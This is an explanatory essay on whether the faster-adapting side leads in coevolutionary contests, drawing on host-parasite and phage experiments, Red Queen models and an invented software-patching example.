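# Adaptation speed and which side leads in coevolutionary contests

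## Background: contests in which each side adapts to the other

A coevolutionary contest is a conflict in which each side's changes create pressure on the other side to change. Hosts and parasites are the standard case in biology. When a parasite gets past the defences of most hosts, the few hosts that can stop it leave more offspring. Once those hosts are common, the parasites that can infect them do better. Similarly, in computer security, attackers look for flaws in software, defenders repair them, and attackers look for new ones.

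A common claim about both is that the faster side leads. In biology, parasites usually have shorter generations than their hosts, and *Diversity and specificity in the interaction between Caenorhabditis elegans and the pathogen*, a study of a roundworm and a bacterium that infects it, gives this as the reason parasites can adapt rapidly to new types of host. *Parasitic plants have increased rates of molecular evolution across all three genomes* suggests that the faster turnover of generations in parasites "may help them get ahead in the arms race". That study does not test the idea, because it compares parasitic plants with their free-living relatives and not with their hosts.

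In computer security, attackers correspond to parasites. A company that installs software updates once a month gives attackers up to a month to exploit flaws they have found since the last update, and many people conclude that defenders who patch on a schedule will always be behind.

### The Red Queen hypothesis

Much of the language for such contests comes from "A New Evolutionary Law", a 1973 paper by the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. Several leading journals rejected it, according to *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022), and Van Valen founded his own journal to print it.

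Van Valen began with the fossil record, where in group after group, old species seemed just as likely to die out as young ones. If N₀ species start out together and face a constant extinction rate δ per million years, the number left after t million years is N(t) = N₀e^(−δt), and half of them have died out after ln 2/δ million years. With a δ of 0.1, that is about 7 million years, and the survivors face the same odds over the next 7 million. Van Valen called this the Law of Constant Extinction. It is puzzling if evolution is steady improvement, because older lineages have had more time to improve and should be safer.

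Leigh Van Valen argued that most of a species' environment consists of other species, which also evolve. Each adaptation in one species makes life harder for its neighbours until they adapt too. So all of them keep changing, but on average none becomes fitter relative to the rest. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

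The fossil law has since been challenged. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, Van Valen looked back at his early critics and conceded only that his threshold for rejecting poor data had been a little too lenient. More recently, the magazine Nautilus reported that researchers at the University of Zurich had refuted the law for sharks and rays, using 20,000 fossils that span 145 million years. A rival account of what drives evolution, the Court Jester model, holds that species rarely evolve or die out except when the climate or some other part of the physical world changes unpredictably. Solé expects Red Queen effects to dominate over short periods and physical causes to matter more over long ones. Contests between a host and its parasite take place over short periods, so they can occur whether or not the fossil law holds.

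Biologists later applied the Red Queen hypothesis to contests between hosts and parasites, to explain why sex persists even though asexual females can each produce more offspring. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises the reasoning. Parasites adapt to whichever host type is most common. An asexual mother's offspring are copies of her, so a successful asexual line soon becomes common and parasites adapt to it, while sexual parents produce rare combinations of genes that parasites have not yet adapted to. This use of the hypothesis is, as the blogger rpg (2010) puts it in *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*, "something a bit different" from Van Valen's own, which was to explain extinction over millions of years.

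*Antibiotic-driven escape of host in a parasite-induced Red Queen dynamics* describes the cycle as "winnerless". Parasite strain P1 infects the common host type, H1. Hosts of another type, H2, escape infection and become common. P1 runs short of hosts, a new strain P2 that can infect H2 takes over, and H2 then faces the same pressure H1 did.

The Red Queen hypothesis explains why both sides keep changing, but it doesn't predict that the faster one will pull ahead. We also can't assume that a given pair is in such a cycle. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* notes that biologists have rarely been able to observe more than a few successive swings in nature, because the laboratory work is so demanding. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) built a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three went on adapting in only a very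 small minority of the possible outcomes. A three-species game is limited evidence about nature, but it is a good reason to check that both sides are still changing before asking which changes faster.

### A bacterium and the virus that infects it

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. The phage is the parasite and the bacterium is its host. The phage attaches to a molecule on the surface of the cell, injects its genes and multiplies inside. Many kinds of phage then burst the cell to get out. A mutation in the bacterium that alters the surface molecule can keep the phage out, and a mutation in the phage can let it attach again.

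Infectivity is the share of hosts that a parasite can infect. Resistance is the share of parasites that a host can withstand. Experimenters measure both by exposing many host strains to many parasite strains and counting the combinations that lead to infection. For example, *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) reports that phages could infect from under 10 to nearly 40 per cent of bacterial samples from horse chestnut leaves in the United Kingdom, depending on the tree.

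Generation time is the average time from one generation to the next. The same review gives it for three pairs:

| Host and parasite | Host generation | Parasite generation |
|---|---|---|
| Chestnut-leaf bacteria and phages | typically under 1 day | typically under 1 hour |
| Ribwort plantain, a meadow plant, and powdery mildew | 3 months (sexual) | 7–12 days |
| The waterflea *Daphnia dentifera* and a parasitic yeast | 1 week (asexual) | 10–20 days |

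The first two pairs fit the common picture, but in the third the parasite is the slower side, so even the premise of the claim needs checking case by case. Migration, the movement of individuals and their genes between populations, can also speed up adaptation, because newcomers can carry useful variants that the local population lacks.

What it means to be ahead depends on how the two sides interact. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three patterns. In an escalation, each side gains by exceeding the other on a single scale, as when a plant evolves thicker fruit walls and a weevil evolves a longer snout to drill through them. Here "ahead" has a plain meaning, since one can compare the wall with the snout. In a fluctuating contest the parasite's traits have to match the host's, as a key matches a lock, and the host types that are rare today do best. A parasite can then be well placed this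 year and badly placed a few years later without having become any better or worse in general. The remaining pattern is a chase, in which hosts evolve new traits that take them away from the parasite's current abilities and parasites follow. (Some biologists use "Red Queen" for the fluctuating pattern only and call escalation an "arms race", *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution in a protist* among them.)

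The same two species can shift from one pattern of coevolution to another. When researchers let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called phi-2 evolve together in the laboratory, resistance and infectivity both rose for a long time and then levelled off, although new types of bacterium and phage kept replacing old ones. The rise apparently stopped because each gain in resistance had harmed the bacteria in other ways and the harm had accumulated. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance harms the bacteria more, the same pair followed a fluctuating pattern from the start.

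### A flaw in software, from discovery to the last patched machine

An invented example introduces the vocabulary of the software contest. Suppose a vendor sells a file-server program that doesn't check the length of file names. This flaw, called a vulnerability, lets anyone who sends the program a long enough name overwrite part of the machine's memory and run commands on it. A researcher finds the vulnerability on 1 March and tells the vendor privately.

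On 31 March the vendor releases a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and discloses the flaw by publishing a notice that describes it. This disclosure helps defenders, who now know they have something to fix, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the vendor changed. On 5 April one attacker has an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, and begins to attack.

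One customer runs the program on 1,000 machines, and the patch protects a machine only once somebody has installed it there. The customer's staff install it on 700 machines by 4 April, on another 290 during the monthly maintenance on 20 April, and on 9 more in May. They install it on the last machine, a backup server everyone had forgotten, on 30 September.

Several measures come out of this story:

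- The time-to-exploit runs from the disclosure or the patch, depending on who is counting, to the first known attack. Here it is 5 days.
- The remediation time is the time an organisation takes to install the fix on its affected systems. For this customer it is 183 days if one waits for the last machine, and 20 days if one is content with 99 per cent of them.
- The exposure window is the time during which attackers have a working exploit and a given machine still lacks the fix. The first 700 machines have no exposure window at all. For the 290 it lasts 15 days, and for the backup server 178.

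Security specialists would call the flaw an n-day because the attack came after the patch. If another attacker had found it independently and used it on 10 March, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone attacks before a patch exists. The time-to-exploit would then have been minus 21 days, and customers could not have prevented the attack by installing patches faster, because the patch did not come out until three weeks later.

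The parallel with bacteria and phages is inexact in places. A resistant bacterium's offspring inherit its resistance, but people have to install a patch on each machine. Mutations arise regardless of what the other side is doing, while an attacker can study the defender's latest move and build on it. Software also has no generation time. The defenders' speed depends instead on at least two delays, the time to write a patch (30 days in the example) and the time to install it. A vendor that halves the writing time does not shorten a customer's delay in installing the patch.

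### Speed, lead and outcome

People who say that the faster side leads often treat three questions as one. The first, about speed, is which side changes more in a given time. The second, about the lead, is which side's current versions do better against the other side's current versions. The third, about the outcome, is which side suffers more in the end, whether in deaths, lost offspring or stolen data.

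The file server example shows that the side that adapts faster can fall behind, and that the side that is ahead can still suffer the greater harm. Suppose that the attackers improve their exploit every week while the customer patches once a month. The attackers adapt faster, and on 5 April they are also doing well, since the exploit works on 300 of the 1,000 machines. By 21 April it works on only 10, so the defenders are ahead by number of machines. But if one of those 10 is the backup server and it holds copies of all the customer's records, a single break-in there may do the customer more harm than the loss of the other 999 machines.

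In contests between organisms, too, rapid reproduction may not be enough to put a side in the lead. In an experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the rapidly reproducing phage Qβ, the bacterium seems to have adapted first. *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* reconstructs a likely sequence from measurements of how well each side did at different stages. In that sequence, the bacterium's resistance rose, the phage caught up once a suitable mutation happened to appear, and then the bacterium improved again before the phage did. The paper presents this reconstruction only as plausible.

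The waterfleas and their yeast are a more extreme case because, as far as anyone can tell, only the host evolves, and it also has the shorter generations. Penczykowski and colleagues report that yeast samples from different lakes did not differ in infectivity, and that the yeast did not respond to selection in the laboratory. Yet the yeast, which must kill its host to spread, still infects more than 60 per cent of the waterfleas in the worst epidemics, though most epidemics peak below 10 per cent. Some waterflea populations became more resistant during an epidemic, but others became more susceptible, because selection can favour producing more offspring over resisting the yeast, depending on the food and predators in the lake.

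A parasite's success and its host's injury are also separate measurements. Hen fleas reproduced less on great tits from their own area than on tits from elsewhere, but nestlings grew less well with local fleas than with foreign ones. Flea reproduction and nestling growth would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how well the local hosts were defended. Conversely, a parasite can persist while doing little damage to the host population. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes many laboratory cultures in which phages survived at low density while the bacteria remained about as numerous as in the control cultures.

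In some theoretical work on mutualism, where two species help each other, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to take the larger share of the benefits. Solé credits this idea, known as the Red King effect, to Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann. Because it concerns mutualism, it does not apply directly to parasites or attackers, but it rules out any general law that faster change brings greater gain.

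To judge the claim in a particular contest, one should first test which side is ahead, for instance by setting each side against past and future versions of the other. One should then find out what makes each side fast, since generation time is only one candidate. The next step is to measure how long each side takes to adapt, from the same starting point where possible, and calculate how many infections or exposed machines result from the difference. Where AI automates the work of both attackers and defenders, any of these times can change, and the steps have to be repeated with new measurements.

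## How to test which side is ahead

Biologists use two kinds of experiment to test whether a parasite or its host is ahead. A cross-infection experiment pairs parasites with hosts from different places, and a time-shift experiment pairs them with hosts from different dates. Cross-infection works for most species. A time-shift experiment requires organisms that survive freezing or can lie dormant for years, so for many species biologists can only do cross-infection experiments.

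### Cross-infection between places

A biologist might want to test whether a parasitic worm or the snail it infects is ahead in two lakes. She collects snails and worms from both lakes, keeps them all under the same laboratory conditions, and exposes some snails from each lake to worms from each lake. Two of the four combinations are sympatric, meaning that the snails and worms come from the same place, and the other two are allopatric, meaning that they come from different places. She measures the share of snails infected in each combination. With N places there are N² combinations, so eight places require 64, of which only 8 are sympatric.

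If the worms infect snails from their own lake more often than snails from the other lake, they are locally adapted. *Self- / Non-Self-Recognition and Local Adaptation* explains that parasites that track the host types common where they live should infect those hosts better than hosts from elsewhere. The opposite result is also possible. When infection is the only measure, local adaptation on one side normally means local maladaptation on the other, as Koskella and Parr (2015) point out in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*. They add that local adaptation doesn't prove coevolution. The snails in the two lakes may have become different for an unrelated reason, such as the water, and the worms may have adapted to the snails they found.

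*Identifying coevolving loci using interspecific genetic correlations* defines local adaptation a little differently, as infection of local hosts compared with infection of all hosts, local ones included. If P_ij is the share of hosts from place j that parasites from place i infect, then

L = (average of P_ij where i = j) − (average of all P_ij).

With two places, L is half the difference between sympatric and allopatric infection. With many places the two measures are nearly equal.

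For a single population, there are two ways to make the comparison. One can take the worms of one lake and see how they do on snails from home and from away, or take the snails of one lake and see how local and foreign worms do on them. These can disagree, as some invented figures show:

| | North snails | South snails |
|---|---|---|
| North worms | 50% | 70% |
| South worms | 30% | 50% |

South snails are easier for any worm to infect, and North worms are better at infecting any snail. These general differences can look like local adaptation or its opposite, depending on the comparison. North worms do worse at home (50 per cent) than away (70 per cent), so they look badly adapted to their own snails. But on North snails they do better than South worms (50 against 30 per cent), so they also look well adapted. Averaged over the whole table, sympatric and allopatric infection are both 50 per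 cent, but an experimenter who tests only some of the combinations can't calculate those averages. Such general differences do occur. *Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus* reports consistent differences between populations, both in how well a tapeworm grows and in how well the fish resist it.

### Why a locally adapted parasite may be behind

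Now suppose that the same snails also carry a fungus and a virus, and that the biologist tests both:

| | North snails | South snails |
|---|---|---|
| North fungus | 90% | 80% |
| South fungus | 80% | 90% |
| North virus | 20% | 10% |
| South virus | 10% | 20% |

The fungus and the virus each infect local snails 10 percentage points more often than snails from elsewhere, so they are equally locally adapted. Yet the snails resist the fungus in only 15 per cent of encounters and the virus in 85 per cent. The sign of local adaptation can also mislead about which side is ahead. A fungus that infected 80 per cent of local snails and 90 per cent of snails from elsewhere would be locally maladapted, but the snails would still resist it in only 15 per cent of encounters overall.

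Many biologists have nevertheless taken the locally adapted species to be the one that is ahead. *Spatial Scales of Host-Parasite Adaptation* (2022) lists five papers that do so and three that object. One of the three is *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom* (2017) by Scott Nuismer, a biologist at the University of Idaho. It uses mathematical models to split a parasite's infectivity into a part from local adaptation and a part from global adaptation. In the invented figures, the fungus's 90 per cent at home could be split into 85 points for infecting snails in general and 5 extra points for infecting its local snails. The virus's 20 per cent would split into 15 points and 5.

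Nuismer then builds an index of which species is ahead, called coevolutionary advantage, and compares it with local adaptation in computer simulations of coevolving hosts and parasites. The sizes of the local and global parts are largely independent, so whether parasites are locally adapted is a poor guide to which side has the advantage. He also concludes that most existing studies sampled too few populations to give reliable results.

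These are results from models, but there is a simple reason to believe the main one. *Identifying coevolving loci* gives a formula for L that goes back to earlier work by Nuismer and Sylvain Gandon:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Yⱼ).

Here i and j stand for types of parasite and host instead of places. Parasite type i infects host type j at rate αᵢⱼ, and Xᵢ and Yⱼ are how common those types are in each place. The covariance is positive if parasite type i tends to be common in the places where host type j is common. So parasites are locally adapted when they are common in the same places as the hosts they infect best.

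If every parasite becomes better at infecting every host by the same amount, L doesn't change. The shares of the types in a place always add up to 1, so the covariances add up to zero and an equal increase in every αᵢⱼ cancels out. For example, the virus could gain 70 points on every snail in both lakes, which would make it as dangerous as the fungus, and its local adaptation would stay the same.

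To tell which side is ahead, we therefore need to know the level of infection as well as the difference between home and away. We also need a standard for judging that level, and 50 per cent is not always the right one. A parasite that releases thousands of spores from each infected snail may spread quickly even if 85 per cent of encounters lead to no infection.

### Setting one side against the other's past and future

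If each side's gains cancel the other's, a biologist who measured infection every month would see no change, and might conclude that neither side was evolving. A time-shift experiment gets around this by holding one side fixed. Researchers store samples of both sides as they evolve, and later expose hosts from one date to parasites from the same date, from the past and from the future. ("Future" here means later than the hosts.)

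Suppose June's phages infect 40 per cent of June's bacteria. July's phages infect 55 per cent of June's bacteria, so the phages have gained 15 points in a month. June's phages infect 20 per cent of July's bacteria, so the bacteria have gained 20 points in the same month. Both sides are adapting, but the bacteria are adapting faster. Pairing phages and bacteria from the same date shows which side is ahead.

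Buckling and Rainey (2002) ran such an experiment with *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and phage phi-2, the pair described in the previous section. They froze samples as the two evolved together. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008) describe the result in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. Researchers measure time in these experiments in transfers, each of which moves a small part of the culture to fresh medium. Two transfers are about 14 generations of bacteria. Phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected more. Buckling and Rainey also tested much longer intervals, and infectivity kept rising from past to future phages. An escalation should produce this pattern, since later phages have had longer to collect useful mutations.

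A time-shift experiment can also show that only one side is still gaining. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* reports on *Ochrobactrum*, another bacterium, and its phage. By the second week, 54 per cent of the bacterial samples resisted the original phage. Later phages were more infective than the original. The phage improved between weeks two and six, but the bacteria's average resistance fell in week four and by week six had only returned to about its week-two level.

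Local adaptation and time-shift experiments can give different answers about which side is ahead. When *P. fluorescens* and its phage evolved in soil, the phages tended to be locally adapted, but a time-shift test showed that the bacteria were adapting faster. Penczykowski and colleagues cite this case as a warning against judging the lead from local adaptation alone.

Waterfleas (*Daphnia*) produce resting eggs that sink into the mud along with the spores of their parasites. Houwenhuyse, Macke and colleagues (2017) explain in *Back to the future in a petri dish* that each layer of mud holds the eggs and spores of a particular period. Researchers can therefore take a core of sediment, hatch eggs from different layers and expose the animals to parasites from the same layer or another one. Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) did this for about 30 years of the history of *Daphnia magna* and its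 bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa*. The parasites infected waterfleas from their own time better than waterfleas from earlier or later periods.

This doesn't fit escalation. If the parasites had simply become more and more infective, later parasites should have done best on the older hosts.

### How one model produces both patterns

Gandon and colleagues explain the waterflea result with a simple model of a fluctuating contest, in which parasites have to match their hosts. There are two types of host and two matching types of parasite. The share of hosts of type 1, h, and the share of parasites of type 1, p, rise and fall as waves:

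h(t) = ½ + A sin(Bt)

p(t) = ½ + A′ sin(Bt − C)

A and A′ are the sizes of the swings, and B sets how fast they go, so a full cycle takes T = 2π/B. The parasites lag behind the hosts by an angle C, which is a delay of CT/2π in time.

Now take parasites from a date D years after the hosts, with D negative if the parasites are older. Averaged over a full cycle, the share of hosts they infect is

W(D) = ½ + AA′ cos(C − BD).

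The cosine is largest when D equals the delay. Parasites therefore do best on hosts from slightly earlier, because they have just adapted to those hosts.

To see what an experimenter would find, let both swings be 0.3, the value Gandon and colleagues use in their illustration, and suppose that a cycle takes 8 years and the parasites are 1 year behind. The formula then gives:

| Time between samples | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites |
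|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| 4 years | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| 8 years | 56% | 56% | 56% |

With samples 1 year apart, infection rises from past to future, as it did with the phages. With samples 4 years apart, contemporary parasites are the most infective, as they were with the waterfleas. With samples 8 years apart, the cycle has returned to its starting point, so the samples show no difference. The contest is the same in all three rows, and only the time between samples changes.

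Escalating and fluctuating contests both produce a rise in infectivity over short intervals, so a short-term rise can't distinguish them. Buckling and Rainey's result is evidence for an escalation because infectivity kept rising over long intervals.

The waterflea pattern also tells us something about the parasites. Contemporary parasites do better than both past and future ones only if W(0) is greater than W(D) and W(−D), and Gandon and colleagues show that this requires

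C/π < D/T < 1 − C/π.

The samples must be more than twice the delay apart, but less than a full cycle minus twice the delay. In the example, that means between 2 and 6 years. Both limits can be met only if the delay is less than a quarter of a cycle (C < π/2). If the parasites were 3 years behind instead of 1, contemporary parasites would infect 44 per cent of hosts, and parasites from 4 years earlier or later would infect 56 per cent.

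Gandon and colleagues conclude that the waterfleas' parasites follow their hosts closely and have the greater evolutionary potential, meaning the capacity to respond to selection. Shorter generations, stronger selection or more genetic variation could each produce this, and the pattern doesn't show which did. The argument also relies on a model with only two types of each species, fitted by eye to a pattern with three points: past, contemporary and future.

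A layer of mud contains many generations, and Decaestecker and colleagues had noticed in their simulations that mixing generations could change the pattern, but their thicker samples were also further apart in time. Gandon and colleagues separate the two effects. If each sample covers a period of length G, the cosine term shrinks by a factor of [sin(BG/2)/(BG/2)]². For samples that cover half a cycle, this factor is about 0.4, so the 56 and 44 per cent in the example become roughly 53 and 47. Mixing makes the differences smaller without changing their order, though the time between samples can change it.

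The same model shows when local adaptation is informative. If different ponds are at different stages of the cycle, foreign hosts are like hosts from random dates. The cosine term averages to zero over all dates, so parasites infect half of the foreign hosts, compared with ½ + AA′ cos C of their local hosts. The parasites are therefore locally adapted if they are less than a quarter of a cycle behind. In a fluctuating contest, the sign of local adaptation thus shows how closely the parasites are following, if one samples enough ponds. It still wouldn't reveal an improvement that helped the parasites against every type of host.

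### Phages and bacteria in horse chestnut leaves

Britt Koskella and her colleagues have run both kinds of experiment on the bacteria that live inside horse chestnut leaves and the phages that infect them. In 2011 they found that phages were equally good at infecting bacteria from their own leaf and from other leaves on the same tree, but worse at infecting bacteria from neighbouring trees. In a 2013 time-shift experiment, they found that bacteria were most resistant to phages from a month earlier and least resistant to phages from a month later.

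In 2014 Koskella combined the two designs. She exposed bacteria collected in several different months, some from the phages' own tree and some from other trees, to phages collected in September. On bacteria from their own tree, the phages did best against those from a month or two earlier and worse against those from still earlier in the season. There was no such peak with bacteria from other trees. This is the pattern of a fluctuating contest in which the phages are slightly behind.

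Koskella and Parr then looked at the same contest from the bacteria's side. They collected leaves from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park on four dates between June and September 2011 and froze them. They grew 96 colonies of bacteria per tree from the September leaves, and put drops of 32 phage samples, one for each tree and date, on a layer of each colony's bacteria. A clear spot in the layer the next day meant the phages had killed the bacteria there.

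The September bacteria were more resistant to past phages than to contemporary ones, as expected. But their resistance to past phages didn't depend on whether the phages came from the same tree, or on whether they were one, two or three months old. The phages' gains had worked only briefly and against particular bacteria, while the bacteria's gains worked against all earlier phages, which looks more like escalation. Low phage numbers early in the season can't explain the result, because July's bacteria were highly susceptible to the same samples.

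Koskella and Parr suggest that the difference comes from how phages attach to bacteria. Each phage needs specific adaptations to attach, while a bacterium that loses or changes one surface molecule can escape every phage that relies on it. They also raise the possibility that the same phages circulate among all the trees, in which case the "foreign" phages weren't foreign.

The experiment also showed that bacteria and phages were both adapting, though the balance between them barely changed. Against phages from their own tree and month, 90 per cent of bacteria were resistant in July and 89 per cent in September. Over the same period the bacteria had become more resistant to July's phages, so the phages must have improved by about as much.

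In September, resistance was about 5 points lower against phages from the same tree than against phages from other trees. This difference favours the phages, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Yet the bacteria resisted 89 per cent of their local phages, which resembles the invented virus more than the invented fungus. I would be careful with that figure, because the leaves contain many species of bacteria and phages are often specialists, so some of this resistance may have nothing to do with the contest.

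### How the tests can mislead

Sampling too few places is the most common problem, if Nuismer is right. Suppose that worms have not adapted to their local snails, and that the types of each vary independently from lake to lake. With only two lakes, the one with more type-1 snails will also have more type-1 worms half the time by chance, which will make the worms look locally adapted. Exposing a thousand snails instead of a hundred doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same two lakes more precisely. Among the chestnut trees, the effect of using phages from the same tree differed significantly from tree to tree, so a study of two trees could have come out differently from a study of eight.

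The places also have to be the right distance apart. Koskella's team would have found no local adaptation if they had compared only leaves from the same tree, but in soil, phages do worse on bacteria from just centimetres away. Powdery mildew on ribwort plantain is adapted to clusters of plant populations rather than single ones. Lajeunesse and Forbes, in *Host range and local parasite adaptation*, mention one proposed explanation for such cases, that movement between nearby populations can erase local differences, so that they appear only at certain scales. Places can also be too far apart. An earlier cross-infection experiment with *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa* found no local adaptation, although the sediment from the pond suggests that the parasite follows its host closely. Gandon and colleagues point out that the populations in that experiment came from very distant places, where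 much of the theory of local adaptation may not apply.

A cross-infection test on a single date can also mislead when the contest fluctuates. In the 8-year example, contemporary parasites infect 56 per cent of hosts on average, but the figure varies between about 47 and 65 per cent over the cycle. A biologist who visited one pond in a bad year for the parasites would conclude that they did worse than chance. Time-shift experiments can also miss a cycle if they cover too short a period. Koskella and Parr concede that their bacteria might have lost their resistance to phages from a previous season. Four months also spans many more generations for phages than for bacteria, so the two sides' results aren't strictly comparable.

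Adaptation to the physical environment can look like adaptation to the other side. Gorter, Scanlan and Buckling (2016), in *Adaptation to abiotic conditions drives local adaptation in bacteria and viruses*, let *P. fluorescens* and phage phi-2 evolve together at 8, 17 and 28°C, with six populations at each temperature. They then paired bacteria and phages from the same and different temperatures, and tested them at more than one temperature. Phages were more infective, and bacteria more resistant, at the temperature where they had evolved. Neither side did consistently better or worse against the partners it had evolved with than against others.

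If biologists had moved these phages between a cold site and a warm one and tested them on the bacteria living there, they could easily have seen the phages do better at home and mistakenly credited this to adaptation to local bacteria. Testing everything at one temperature would not have been enough either. Gorter and colleagues say they would then have found no consistent local adaptation of any kind. Other conditions may have different effects. In an earlier study of the same pair, which varied nutrients instead of temperature, the phages did adapt to bacteria from the same conditions.

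Other species are part of the environment too. The *Ochrobactrum* bacteria evolved resistance quickly when they and their phage were the only species in the culture. In a mixed community, only about 4 per cent of the bacterial samples resisted the original phage, and none did before week six. The researchers considered this too little resistance to count as significant coevolution.

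## What makes one side adapt faster: generation time, mutation and migration

The usual reason for expecting parasites to lead is their short generation time. Selection works on each new generation, so a parasite with twenty generations a year goes through twenty rounds of selection while a host that breeds annually goes through one. But biologists rarely rest the argument on generation time alone. *Strong Gene Flow Undermines Local Adaptations in a Host Parasite System* (Seppä, Bonelli and colleagues, 2020) gives a common version, in which parasites generally have larger populations, shorter generations, and higher mutation and migration rates than their hosts, so they usually have more genetic diversity and should be ahead. A parasite can have one of these four advantages without the others.

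Cross-infection experiments commonly find parasites locally adapted, but less consistently than expected if parasites generally had the advantage. Kaltz and Shykoff reviewed the evidence in *Local adaptation in host-parasite systems* (1998). Morgan, Brockhurst and colleagues write in *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites* (2007) that the review suggests either side may have the advantage, "not always parasites as common wisdom suggests". Lively (2018) still called the results "somewhat mixed". A locally adapted parasite isn't necessarily ahead, as Nuismer objects, but much of the research on what makes one side adapt faster relies on this measure.

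### Waiting for a useful variant

Selection can favour only variants that exist. If a population doesn't yet have a useful variant, it has to wait for a mutation, and the number of new mutants it can expect in a year is

new mutants a year = N × μ × g.

N is the number of individuals born in each generation, μ is the share of them with the useful mutation, and g is the number of generations a year.

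In an invented lake, a million snails breed once a year, and a parasitic worm kills every snail it infects before the snail can breed. The worms have 20 generations a year of 25,000 members each, so they kill 500,000 snails a year, or half of them. In both species, one newborn in a million has a mutation that helps it against the other side. The snails get 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 1 = 1 useful mutant a year, and the worms get 25,000 × 0.000001 × 20 = 0.5. The worms breed twenty times as often, but there are only one-fortieth as many of them, so they get half as many useful mutants.

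Changing one thing at a time about the worms gives these results:

| Change to the worms | Useful variants a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 40 generations a year instead of 20 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2,500 worms instead of 25,000 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Useful mutation in 1 newborn in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 25 newcomers per generation, 1 in 100 of them with the useful variant | 5.5 | 9 weeks |

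In the formula, doubling the population size, the mutation rate or the number of generations doubles the supply, so the importance of each depends on how much it differs between the two sides. In the last row, only one worm in a thousand comes from elsewhere, but these migrants bring in ten times as many useful variants as mutation produces.

A useful variant also has to spread. Resistant snails are twice as likely to survive as susceptible ones, so the ratio of resistant to susceptible snails doubles each generation. Starting from one snail in a million, resistance takes 20 generations to reach half the population, which for snails is 20 years. If a useful worm variant has the same advantage and starts in one worm in 25,000, it takes about 15 generations, or nine months, to reach half the population. Including the wait for the variant to appear, the worms take less than three years and the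 snails 21. So the worms adapt faster even though they get fewer mutants.

But now suppose that the worms need two mutations at once, and that only one newborn in 100 million has both. They will wait 200 years on average, and the snails will adapt long before them. Halving the worms' generation time would halve the wait and the spread, but 100 years is still far too slow. (The real waits would be longer on both sides, because many useful mutants die out by chance while they are rare.)

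A large population also holds on to the variation it already has. In *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, Papkou, Schalkowski and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of population size on coevolution between the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and a bacterium that infects it. They kept 16 populations at 100 worms and 16 at 3,000, and cut another 16 from 3,000 to 100 at every fifth transfer. All of them went through one generation a week for 23 generations at the same density, so the groups differed in population size but not in generation time.

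Evolved worms from all three groups carried more eggs than their ancestors when exposed to the original bacterium. The first comparison at the end of the experiment found no significant difference between large and small populations, but a second, with more populations and two doses of the bacterium, found that worms from large populations consistently had more eggs. The third group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The worms did not become more resistant, and if anything became less so. The researchers collected eggs from dead worms as well as living ones, so the experiment selected for egg production and not for survival.

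New mutations probably explain little of the difference. A population of 3,000 produces only 69,000 worms in 23 generations, so a one-in-a-million mutation would be unlikely to appear. But the worms came from a genetically diverse stock, and a small population loses more of that diversity by chance. An idealised population of N individuals loses a share 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation. Over 23 generations, a population of 100 worms would lose 11 per cent and one of 3,000 would lose 0.4 per cent.

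### How migration supplies variation and removes differences

Migrants can bring variants that have already arisen and undergone selection in another population. In 1996 Gandon and four colleagues modelled this in a metapopulation, a set of populations that exchange migrants. Parasites in the model should be locally adapted only when they migrate more than their hosts, as Lion and Gandon (2015) summarise in *Evolution of spatially structured host–parasite interactions*.

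In the ponds described in the previous section, hosts and parasites fluctuate, and each pond is at a different stage of the cycle. The parasites in a pond can follow a change in their hosts only if the matching type of parasite is still there. If that type has been useless for several years, it may have died out in this pond while it flourished in the next one. A few parasites from the next pond are enough to bring it back. Host migration likewise helps the hosts by bringing in types that the local parasites can't infect. If both sides migrate equally and respond to migration in the same way, the two effects cancel out.

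The benefit depends on the ponds being different, and migration makes them more alike. If a share m of each pond's parasites comes from a common pool in every generation, migration shrinks any difference between two ponds by a factor of 1 − m per generation. After ten generations, about 90 per cent of a difference is left at 1 per cent migration, but only about 0.1 per cent at 50 per cent migration. Unless selection rebuilds the differences faster than migration removes them, every pond ends up with the same mix of parasites, and local adaptation falls to zero however well those parasites infect. Lion and Gandon note that in several models high migration on both sides also synchronises the populations' cycles, so newcomers bring types that are already common.

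The 1996 model makes the strong assumption that a host killed by a parasite turns directly into new parasites, much as a predator turns prey into offspring. Models of this kind also often hold population sizes fixed. Lion and Gandon therefore ran a new simulation in which numbers can rise and fall. Hosts occupy the sites of a square grid. There are two host types and two parasite strains, and each strain can infect only one type. New parasites and newborn hosts each land on either a neighbouring site or a random one.

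Parasites again became locally adapted when they dispersed more widely than their hosts, and the more locally adapted they were, the fewer hosts there were. But the largest share of hosts was infected when both species dispersed widely and neither was very locally adapted.

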